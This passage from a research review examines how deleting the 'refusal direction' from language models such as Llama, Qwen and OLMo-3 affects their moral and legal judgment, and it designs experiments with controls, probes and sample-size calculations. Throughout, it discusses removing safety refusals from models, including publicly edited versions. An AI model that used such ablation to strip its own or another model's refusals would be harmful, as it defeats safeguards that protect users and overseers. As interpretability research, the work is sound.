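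| OLMo-3 | 57.5% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.79 | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 0.875 → 0.812 | 42 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 0.75 → 0.604 | 36 → 29 |

The changes in OLMo-3 and Qwen are within the range that Reblitz-Richardson found when deleting random directions, but Llama's loss of seven scenarios is outside it. Deleting a random direction left Llama's accuracy at 0.747 ± 0.007, so it typically changed the total by no more than one scenario. Even random edits of twice the strength left accuracy at 0.74.

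Deleting random directions is a fairly weak control, because most of them contain little information that a model uses. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also deleted a meaningful feature, a "persona" direction that separates text in an assistant's voice from text in a neutral voice. Llama's accuracy stayed at 0.75. These controls make the result much more informative than the similar pattern that Siu and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen without them.

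When the edit removed only half of the component along the refusal direction, Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests, the same as before the edit. But it judged four fewer scenarios correctly, a drop in accuracy of 0.083 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.17). At full strength, the drop was 0.146 (0.06 to 0.25). Because Llama's judgment got worse at a strength that left its refusal rate unchanged, the loss of refusal did not cause the decline.

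Weakening the refusal direction could change a model's moral verdicts before it changes its refusals, even if the direction matters no more for judgment than for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 2 along the direction, and harmful requests score about 5. Halving the scores leaves them at about 2.5, so the model still refuses those requests. A moral verdict that depends partly on the same score could flip after a much smaller change if the case was close.

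Refusal and moral judgment are thus causally entangled in Llama, but their geometric overlap would not have predicted that Llama would suffer the greatest loss. The share of the refusal direction's length that lies in a moral subspace was lowest in Llama, at 0.071, compared with 0.104 in OLMo-3 and 0.127 in Qwen. The comparison is rough because a single dimension in Llama and Qwen holds a large part of the variation in activations and distorts such measurements.

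Reblitz-Richardson uses the patching result to argue that Llama's refusal direction carries the broad moral content its refusals depend on, so deleting the direction damages judgment. This explanation is plausible but leaves out a step. Patching shows that moral content influences refusal, but the refusal direction comes after that influence, so deleting it should not by itself disrupt Llama's earlier processing of moral content. Judgment would suffer only if later parts of Llama also use the refusal direction to reach a moral verdict, and nobody has tested whether they do. The match between the two experiments rests on two clear cases, since Qwen's result is unresolved in the first and Qwen lost only three scenarios in the second.

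Llama may also just have become more lenient. The study doesn't report how many of the seven scenarios were wrongful acts that Llama began to accept and how many were innocent acts that it began to condemn.

A larger test on OLMo-3 used 120 judgment questions and a different form of ablation. Accuracy was 0.742 before the edit and 0.750 after it, while edits using five random directions gave between 0.733 and 0.750. The edit did not remove refusal, so these results are not good evidence that judgment survives its loss. After the edit, the model answered 17 of 100 harmful requests that it had previously refused, but refused 33 that it had previously answered.

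Another result from the same test fits neither position neatly. Deleting the judgment direction made OLMo-3 refuse 12 more harmful requests and answer none that it had refused before, so judging and refusing are connected even in the model that seemed to separate them. But the deletion did not lower the accuracy of the model's moral judgments, which was 0.758. Either the edit was too weak, or OLMo-3 does not need this direction to judge. If it does not need it, the score along the direction may not measure judgment well, which would also cast doubt on the transfer figures of up to 0.66 that depend on that score.

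### A test with the opposite result

An independent experiment on the same Llama and Qwen models found the opposite pattern. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) deleted the refusal direction from four small models to study whether the models could criticise and correct their own harmful answers. Before and after the edit, they tested the models on standard benchmarks, including ETHICS, MMLU and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The figures below are percentages of correct answers for three of the models.

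| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | 60.2 → 59.4 | 73.7 → 53.7 | 73.7 → 71.8 |
| SafetyBench, ethics and morality | 82.0 → 80.9 | 85.4 → 77.4 | 84.4 → 81.1 |
| SafetyBench, illegal activities | 86.0 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 82.1 | 88.6 → 81.3 |
| SafetyBench, physical health | 87.9 → 83.8 | 90.7 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 79.6 |
| MMLU | 68.3 → 68.1 | 74.2 → 70.6 | 72.3 → 71.2 |

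Removing the refusal direction lowered Qwen's moral judgment score by 20 points and Llama's by less than one. Chacón Menke and Phan found that the edited Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong. A model that always says "no" scores about 50% on this test, whatever it knows. Qwen could still identify most harmful situations when it had to choose among several options. Much of its 20-point drop therefore comes from how it answers yes-or-no questions.

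Llama's stable score on ETHICS is weak evidence that the edit preserved its moral judgment. The model started only ten points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. On the SafetyBench questions about ethics, where it started much higher, it lost 1.1 points.

The two studies also used different edits, and in Chacón Menke and Phan's, Qwen's scores fell outside morality too, by 3.6 points on MMLU and 9.2 on a short arithmetic test. Chacón Menke and Phan did not delete random directions for comparison, so their results don't refute Reblitz-Richardson's better-controlled finding about Llama. But they do make it hard to maintain that refusal and moral judgment are entangled in Llama and separate in Qwen, because the same model can look entangled or separate depending on the edit and the form of the question.

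The questions about illegal activities are the closest thing to a legal test in either study. All three models in the table got worse at them, Qwen and Gemma by more than seven points. Those two also lost about as much or more on physical health, which has little to do with law or morality, so the loss seems to affect safety questions generally. Like the compliance cases, the questions about illegal activities may not require knowing any rule.

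### What a perfect probe can miss

Reblitz-Richardson also trained new probes for moral content after each ablation. They were 100% accurate in all three models, as probes had been before ablation. This included Llama, which had become worse at judging scenarios, so the probes evidently can't detect the kind of damage that occurred there. Their accuracy in OLMo-3 therefore doesn't confirm that the edit left its moral knowledge intact.

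One reason is that these are refitted probes, so they can't show whether the rest of the model still uses the information. Another is that the test is too easy. Suppose moral and neutral texts lie 10 standard deviations apart, and an edit cuts the gap to 5. A probe would still classify 99.4% of texts correctly. In an earlier study, Reblitz-Richardson used 16 test texts for each moral concern. With that many, the probe would have a 90% chance of getting every one right, so the edit could halve the separation without changing the score.

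Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured how much random noise had to be added to activations to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. This measure can show differences that probe accuracy misses, because a representation tolerates more noise when it has a wide gap between the classes or several copies of the information. In one experiment, three versions of a model trained on different texts had nearly the same probe accuracy (74% to 75%), but the version trained on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated less noise on average (5.63) than the two trained on more natural text (6.94 and 7.38). The ablation experiment did not include this measure, so any of its three models may have lost some moral information, including the two whose judgment seemed unharmed.

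### One researcher's programme

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one person, Reblitz-Richardson, working with one set of models. Reblitz-Richardson registered the main tests in advance, published the later changes to the plan, released the data, and has been unusually open about mistakes. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) lists six measurements from the programme that looked like findings but turned out to be errors.

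The list shows how fragile such results can be. The conclusion about what OLMo-3's refusals depend on changed twice as the number of pairs grew and the analysis improved. In the noise experiments, late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, until a correction for their larger activations removed most of the difference.

One of the corrections affects the case for separation. In the experiment described in the third section, adding the harm direction reversed 23% of Llama's judgments. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated it with random directions of the same size as a control, the harm direction reversed none, while some random directions reversed more than 60%. The corresponding figure for the larger Qwen2.5-14B has not been checked this way. Llama's loss of moral accuracy under ablation did pass a random-direction test, so it deserves more weight than most results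 in this area, but someone else still needs to repeat the experiment with several hundred scenarios.

### From morality to law

Whether a result about morality applies to law depends partly on whether a model uses the same components for both. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied a similar question in 14 models, including versions of the Llama and Qwen models above. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, and five annotators checked what kind of standard each pair involved. The pairs covered morality (comforting or mocking a crying child), prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste and the quality of evidence.

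In each model, Liga and colleagues had identified ten attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, that strongly influenced moral verdicts. They then copied each head's output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one. The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms (ratio 1.00, 97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Disabling them removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

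When asked which standard a phrase involved, the models preferred the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on their verdicts. In most of the eight smaller models, deleting a direction specific to moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 8%.

Liga and colleagues did not test law as a standard. If it behaves like the four they did test, a model that judges conduct less well after ablation should also become worse at saying whether conduct is lawful, because both judgments would depend on the same heads. Llama's result would then be a reason for caution in legal uses too.

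In a further experiment, Liga and colleagues added phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt did not contain the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect for these phrases as for phrases about norms. The heads seem to respond to whether something is good or bad for people in a very general sense, which limits the preceding argument.

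Such a signal would help a model classify embezzlement as illegal, because embezzlement sounds bad, but it would not help with the data-storage example, where changing the limit reverses only the legal answer. Ablation could weaken this general signal, and with it the model's initial assessment of whether something is illegal, without affecting how well the model compares the number of days with the limit. Ablation could also impair that comparison without damaging the model's moral judgment, which seems to have been unharmed in OLMo-3.

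## An experiment that would settle the question for legal rules

No published study seems to test a model's knowledge of statutes, or its ability to apply a stated rule, before and after refusal ablation. The SafetyBench questions about illegal activities come closest in subject, but a model may be able to answer them without knowing any rule.

The closest work in a legal setting concerns the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to draft translations and summaries. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from Llama-3.3-70B and gave it passages from criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences. Refusals fell from 6.8% to zero. Translation quality barely changed, with average ratings from three model judges falling by 0.01 to 0.09 on a five-point scale. The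 summaries may even have improved. A model judge marked 12.3% of the original model's summaries as leaving out or softening details of the offence, compared with 3.7% of the edited model's, although judges did not agree well on this measure.

But a model can translate a ruling faithfully without being able to decide the case. Wuhrmann and colleagues state that they measured faithfulness and tone, not competence in Swiss law. On general benchmarks, their edited model lost 0.7 points on MMLU and 7.1 on TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues found a similar pattern.

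The LessWrong post *What does abliteration actually cost* compares Qwen3.5-27B with a popular edited version, and its results hint at a larger effect on law. The edited version lost 1.42 points on MMLU's humanities questions, more than in any other group. Law makes up 1,763 of the 4,705 questions in that group, so if the whole loss fell on law, legal accuracy dropped by 3.8 points. However, the group also contains 1,241 questions about moral scenarios and moral disputes, which could explain the loss equally well, and the post gives no scores for individual subjects.

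### Separating legality from harm and refusal

A better experiment would start by deriving the refusal direction from refused and answered requests that contain the same share of unlawful conduct, because an imbalance can cause the direction to represent illegality as well as refusal. A researcher could use 200 requests in each group, 100 of them involving unlawful conduct. The refused group would include lawful but cruel requests, such as one for a message to torment a grieving relative. The answered group would include trivial offences, such as crossing an empty street against the light.

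Balancing the requests by legality might produce a direction that doesn't control refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this happened when another researcher, Petrov, matched harmless requests to harmful ones by topic, which is a stricter constraint than balancing legality. The experimenter therefore has to check on new requests that deleting the balanced direction removes refusal. If it doesn't, the experiment can use only the usual direction, and a loss of legal knowledge could then come from the choice of requests used to compute it.

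If the balanced direction works, the experiment should test both it and the usual direction. A loss of legal knowledge with only the usual direction would suggest that illegality in the original requests caused the loss. A loss with both would be much better evidence of entanglement.

The experiment also needs a legality direction that does not contain harm. Researchers can get one from pairs of cases that are equally harmful but differ in legality:

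| Harm | Unlawful | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Driving to work the day after a licence expires | Driving to work the day before it expires |
| Serious | Selling menthol cigarettes the day after a ban begins | Selling them the day before it begins |

The legality direction is the average of the differences within the two rows:

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar h_{\text{slight, unlawful}} - \bar h_{\text{slight, lawful}}) + (\bar h_{\text{serious, unlawful}} - \bar h_{\text{serious, lawful}})\right]$$

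where each h̄ is the average activation for one kind of case. Harm cancels if the two cases in each row are equally harmful, which human raters should check. These two pairs have another problem, since the unlawful act always comes after a date and the lawful one before it. A direction computed from them could represent the word "after". Other pairs have to reverse the order, such as opening a café the day before its licence begins and the day after.

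Even a carefully built direction may not track legality, and Sadhu and colleagues' attempt to build a rule-dependent one failed. A legality direction should therefore have to pass a test on cases where only the rule changes. If no direction passes, the sceptics are right that nobody can yet locate legal rules this way, but researchers can still measure what refusal ablation does to a model's legal answers.

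### Four tests before and after

The original and edited models would take the same four tests.

Statute recall requires the model to state real rules from memory, such as how soon a company must normally report a personal data breach under the GDPR (within 72 hours). Matching questions about non-legal facts, such as melting points, would show whether the model's memory for numbers had worsened in general.

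A test of rule application needs rules that the model can't have memorised, so the prompt should supply invented ones, as the crossed benchmark from Sadhu and colleagues does. The model must be free to reason before it answers, because Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance when it had to answer in one token, which left no room for its score to fall. It also needs a generous length limit, because a practitioner at the Swiss court noticed that the edited Llama wrote longer answers, and a strict limit would cause some correct ones to be scored as errors.

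The moral judgment test should contain equal numbers of wrongful and acceptable acts and score them separately. Researchers can then use a measure from signal detection theory that separates a model's ability to tell the two apart from its leniency:

$$d' = z(p_w) + z(p_a)$$

p_w is the share of wrongful acts that the model calls wrong, p_a is the share of acceptable acts that it calls acceptable, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that gets 80% of both right has a d′ of 1.68. The model that became lenient in the earlier example, with scores of 44% and 97%, still has a d′ of about 1.7. If damage reduces both scores to 70%, d′ falls to 1.05. The same calculation works for violations and compliant cases in the legal test.

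The fourth test measures general ability. It could use the benchmarks on which Yamaguchi and colleagues saw losses in reasoning models: competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Extra Hard). A model that loses five points on both tax problems and mathematics has probably lost some ability to reason, so its lower tax score would be weak evidence that it had lost legal knowledge.

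Testing OLMo-3, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would allow comparison with the earlier results on moral judgment. All four are small and old by current standards, so the experiment should also include at least one larger recent model and one reasoning model.

### Keeping refusals apart from errors

Models sometimes refuse legitimate legal work, and the wording of the prompt can change how often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four models on 1,652 paragraphs of facts from Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments in three languages. Adding a prefix that referred to the court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 19.0% to 40.3% overall, and from 18.8% to 69.0% in English. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the prefix. But Wuhrmann and colleagues found that a one-sentence prompt identifying the model as an assistant at the court halved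 refusals in Llama-3.3-70B. The experiment therefore needs to use exactly the same prompt for the original model and the version with its refusal direction removed.

A model that stops refusing can score higher on a test without judging any better, as with the declined dilemmas discussed earlier. The higher score can also hide damage. Researchers should record correct, wrong, refused and unusable answers separately, then compare accuracy on the questions that both the original and the modified model answered.

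Researchers should also ask each question several times. Wuhrmann and colleagues gave five models every prompt three times and attributed 27% of the variation in refusals and disclaimers to random sampling. With only one run per question, researchers could mistake this randomness for an effect of removing the refusal direction.

### Legal benchmarks as test material

The richest source of questions is the benchmark in *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which contains 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The 2,841 open questions come with reference answers and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as spotting the issue, recalling the rule or applying it. A researcher could use this guidance to see which step an edited model gets wrong. Fan and colleagues point out that earlier legal benchmarks mostly score only the final answer.

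LEXam has several weaknesses for this purpose. All the exams come from one faculty, although they cover both Swiss and international law. They date from 2016 to 2023 and were taken from a public website, so models may have seen them in training. This is a bigger problem for testing application than recall, because a model can repeat a memorised answer instead of reasoning. University restrictions also kept Fan and colleagues from getting the original students' results, so they measured human performance in a separate experiment.

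Fan and colleagues made all 4,696 multiple-choice questions by recombining statements from 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions, and they chose the wrong options at random. A model that knows one statement may be able to eliminate several options without knowing the rest. Many questions also share material, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,696 unrelated questions would.

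Three language models grade each open answer, and the lowest score counts, a method that agreed well with legal experts. Using the same graders before and after ablation removes any constant bias from the comparison. A bias towards a particular tone could still distort it, because ablation can change how cautious an answer sounds.

Compliance benchmarks are often worse for this purpose, though they look more relevant. Sadhu and colleagues tested a simple word-frequency classifier on seven public benchmarks without giving it the rules. They judged four solvable from wording alone, so an edited model could lose all knowledge of the rules and still do well on them. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench and 0.957 on AIReg-Bench, which has labels from human experts.

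| Material | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LEXam, open questions | Recall and application in realistic problems | Public exams from one faculty, graded by models |
| LEXam, multiple choice | A quick check of legal knowledge | Reused statements and random wrong options |
| MMLU's law subjects | Comparison with earlier ablation studies | Old public questions, with no separate test of application |
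| Crossed rules and scenarios | Application of a supplied rule | 200 templates, all based on numerical limits |
| ContractNLI | Application to real legal text | Contracts instead of statutes |
| OmniCompliance, DynaBench, SafePyramid, AIReg-Bench | Showing what a model can infer without the rule | Wording often gives away the answer |

The best main test would be a larger version of the crossed benchmark that covers more than numerical limits, for example by including exceptions, definitions and conflicts between two rules. Testing on LEXam's open questions would then show whether the result also holds for problems a law student would recognise.

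Using a model's own answers to select only the cases in which the rule clearly matters, as Sadhu and colleagues did, would bias a test of ablation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each case right, and a researcher keeps the cases it got right on one run, its starting score is 100%. On a second run it would average 80%, an apparent loss of 20 points without any edit. To avoid this, a different model should select the cases, or the original model should take the final test again.

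### Controls for the edit

Deleting a random direction is the most basic control. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares it with refusal ablation on 1,000 MMLU questions in six models. Refusal ablation lowered accuracy most in Qwen3-32B, from 74.7% to 72.6%, while accuracy after deleting a random direction was 74.8%. If a tenth of the answers changed, this drop is about two standard errors, so it could be a real but small effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, both edits slightly raised the score.

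Deleting a random direction usually changes activations much less than deleting the refusal direction does, even though both directions have length 1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, deleting a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. The experiment should therefore include 19 random edits, each scaled to move activations as far as refusal ablation does. If the refusal direction were no different from the random ones, ablating it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest loss of legal knowledge among the 20 edits.

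Deleting an unrelated but meaningful direction, such as one for formal style, would show whether removing any information the model uses harms its performance. Formal style is a demanding control because legal texts are formal. A comparison with LEACE would show how much of any loss occurred because the edit was crude.

Researchers should also vary the strength of the edit:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(r \cdot h)\,r$$

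with α at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the refusal direction carries legal information, the loss should generally grow with α. A sudden loss at full strength would suggest that the edit had pushed the later layers outside the range they can handle.

The experiment should also check that the original and edited models receive the same prompts. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła compared input token counts for the original and edited Qwen models and found that they matched in all 1,080 cases. This check takes little work and can catch formatting errors that could be mistaken for effects of the edit.

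Frozen and refitted legality probes would help show whether the edit erased legal information or only changed how the model encodes it. If both probes succeed but the model's answers get worse, the damage occurred somewhere the probes don't measure, such as the step that turns information into an answer.

*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports that after ablation, a probe's accuracy at separating true from false statements in a Qwen model barely changed (0.873 to 0.867), but the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 0.499 to 0.463. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model, so these figures need independent confirmation. Researchers could make the probe test more sensitive by adding noise to the activations, as Reblitz-Richardson did.

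### The reverse test

Besides testing legal knowledge after removing the refusal direction, the experiment should test whether erasing the model's representation of legality changes how often it refuses. This second test should use requests that the original model refuses on some runs and answers on others, because a moderate change in the model's tendency to refuse may not show up on requests it always refuses.

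For this test to work, erasing the legality direction must make the model worse at applying rules. If it doesn't, the model was not relying on that direction, and an unchanged refusal rate would not show whether refusal depends on legality.

Together, the two tests could produce a double dissociation, in which deleting the refusal direction stops the model from refusing but leaves its legal ability intact, while erasing its representation of legality damages legal ability but leaves refusal intact. Both results together would be much stronger evidence that the two are separate than either result alone.

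If both abilities depend on one shared component and refusal needs more of it, a mild edit could stop refusal without lowering legal accuracy, and the abilities would look separate. But any edit to that component strong enough to damage legal ability should also stop refusal. Erasing legality would therefore rule out this explanation if it damaged legal ability and left refusal intact.

| | Erasing legality lowers refusal | Erasing legality leaves refusal intact |
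|---|---|---|
| **Deleting refusal lowers legal accuracy** | The two depend on each other or share a component | Legal judgment uses something in the refusal direction, but refusal does not need legality |
| **Deleting refusal leaves legal accuracy intact** | Refusal uses legality, as a siren uses a smoke sensor | Double dissociation |

A model in the lower left cell would be as good for the taxpayer as one with a double dissociation. Its refusals would depend on knowing that a request is illegal, but it would keep that knowledge if researchers removed the refusals. A double dissociation would show that researchers can remove either ability without much damage to the other. It would not prove that the two abilities share nothing, since both require the model to read the request, for example.

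### Patching between two rules

Interchange patching can test the refusal direction without deleting anything. A researcher would take two prompts about a company that kept personal data for 400 days. The limit is 100 days in the first prompt and 500 in the second, so the company broke the rule only in the first. The prompts differ by only one digit, and the harm is the same in both.

The researcher would copy activations from the 500-day run into the 100-day run until the verdict changes to "compliant", then repeat the patch with only the component along the refusal direction. If this smaller patch reproduces a substantial share of the change, the refusal direction carries information about whether somebody broke the rule. The same patch along the legality direction would show whether that direction carries this information too, and patches along random directions would give a baseline.

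These cases have to be simpler than the crossed ones, because there the model may not have a correct verdict to copy until it has written out its steps. A single comparison of two numbers may be easy enough for the model to answer at once. The researcher should keep only pairs where the model gets both versions right.

Patching would also help separate legal judgment from moral judgment. If the refusal component had no effect on Llama's verdicts when only the storage limit changed, Llama's loss of moral accuracy would probably not extend to this kind of legal question.

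### How many questions the experiment needs

Both versions of a model answer the same questions, so the right test is McNemar's, which *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* applied to refusals, with a correction for multiple comparisons. It compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right, and excludes questions that both versions got right or both got wrong.

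Let ψ be the share of answers that change in either direction, and δ the net loss of accuracy. The number of questions needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of size δ. If 10% of answers change and the net loss is 3 points, n is about 870, with about 57 answers changing from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

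| Answers that change | Net loss to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 430 |
| 10% | 3 points | 870 |
| 17% | 3 points | 1,480 |
| 10% | 5 points | 310 |
| 10% | 1 point | 7,850 |

The 17% row may be realistic for some models. In the rejected post's test of written answers, ablation changed 115 of Qwen's 790 answers from truthful to false and 20 from false to truthful, or 17% in total. A pilot study should measure this share for legal questions before anyone sets the sample size.

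Existing tests are too small to find a modest effect. If 10% of answers changed on Reblitz-Richardson's 48 scenarios, only about five would change. Even if all five went from right to wrong, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions from the same template are not. If ablation stops a model from understanding what "dormant account" means, it may get all four cases in that quadruple wrong. Those four errors come from one failure and should not count as four separate pieces of evidence. For groups of m questions whose changes have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

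$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With four questions per template and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the experiment would need about 2,175 questions from 544 templates. The existing crossed benchmark has 800 questions from 200 templates. Under the same assumption, these are equivalent to about 320 independent questions, enough to detect a loss of five points but not three.

Repeated answers to one question are not independent either. Fafuła dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole weeks instead of single decisions to calculate his confidence intervals. Researchers running the legal test should likewise resample whole templates, keeping each template's questions and repeated answers together.

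Showing that legal accuracy fell by 3 points more than general ability takes about twice as many questions in each test as showing a 3-point fall in legal accuracy alone, because both losses are uncertain. To support the claim that refusal can be separated from legal knowledge, the confidence interval has to exclude a loss large enough to matter. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule one out. If the true change is zero, 870 independent questions give about an 80% chance of excluding a 3-point loss.

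### What each position predicts

The positions predict different results for most of these measurements. The sceptical position is mainly about whether researchers can find legal rules inside a model, so it predicts little about the model's answers.

| Measurement | Refusal is separate | Refusal shares representations | Nobody has located the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute recall after refusal ablation | Unchanged | Falls, perhaps only slightly | No prediction |
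| Rule application after refusal ablation | Unchanged | Falls more than general ability | No prediction |
| Moral judgment after refusal ablation | Unchanged | d′ falls | No prediction |
| General ability after refusal ablation | Unchanged or slightly lower | Unchanged or slightly lower | No prediction |
| Frozen legality probe | Little change | Gets worse | May change, but ignores the rule |
| Refitted legality probe | Little change | Gets worse if the information is gone | May stay accurate even if the model loses the rules |
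| Refusal after erasing legality | May fall, if refusal uses legality | Falls | Depends on how bad the request sounds |
| Rule application after erasing legality | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Patching only the refusal component between two rules | Verdict stays the same | Verdict moves part of the way | Verdict stays the same |

Researchers should run a pilot, then fix their criteria before they see the main results. One of Fafuła's preregistered tests counted decisions with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less, but almost none of the models' decisions had a stated confidence that low. The legal test could fail similarly if its questions are so easy or so hard that accuracy can barely change.

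Rule application should be the main outcome, because it is the ability that existing studies have left untested and the one a taxpayer would depend on most. For a given model, the experiment would confirm entanglement between refusal and legal rules if all of the following were true:

- Deleting the balanced refusal direction lowers accuracy on rule application, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.
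- The loss is larger than the loss from each of the 19 random edits of equal size and from the unrelated meaningful direction.
- The loss is larger than the loss in general ability, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
- The model has become worse at telling violations from compliant cases, as measured by d′, and not just more lenient.

The experiment would refute any practically important entanglement between refusal and legal knowledge if ablation reduced refusals to below 5% and the confidence intervals for both statute recall and rule application excluded a loss of 3 points or more. The refusal threshold is needed because ablation can leave many refusals in place, as it did for Llama in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, and a legal test of such a model could not show what happens when refusal is gone.

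Any other result would leave the question open for that model. If legal accuracy fell by as much as general ability, that would still be a reason not to use the edited model for legal advice, but it would not be evidence that refusal and law share a representation. If Llama met the criteria for entanglement and Qwen met those for separation, the answer would depend on the model, and developers would have to test each model they planned to edit.
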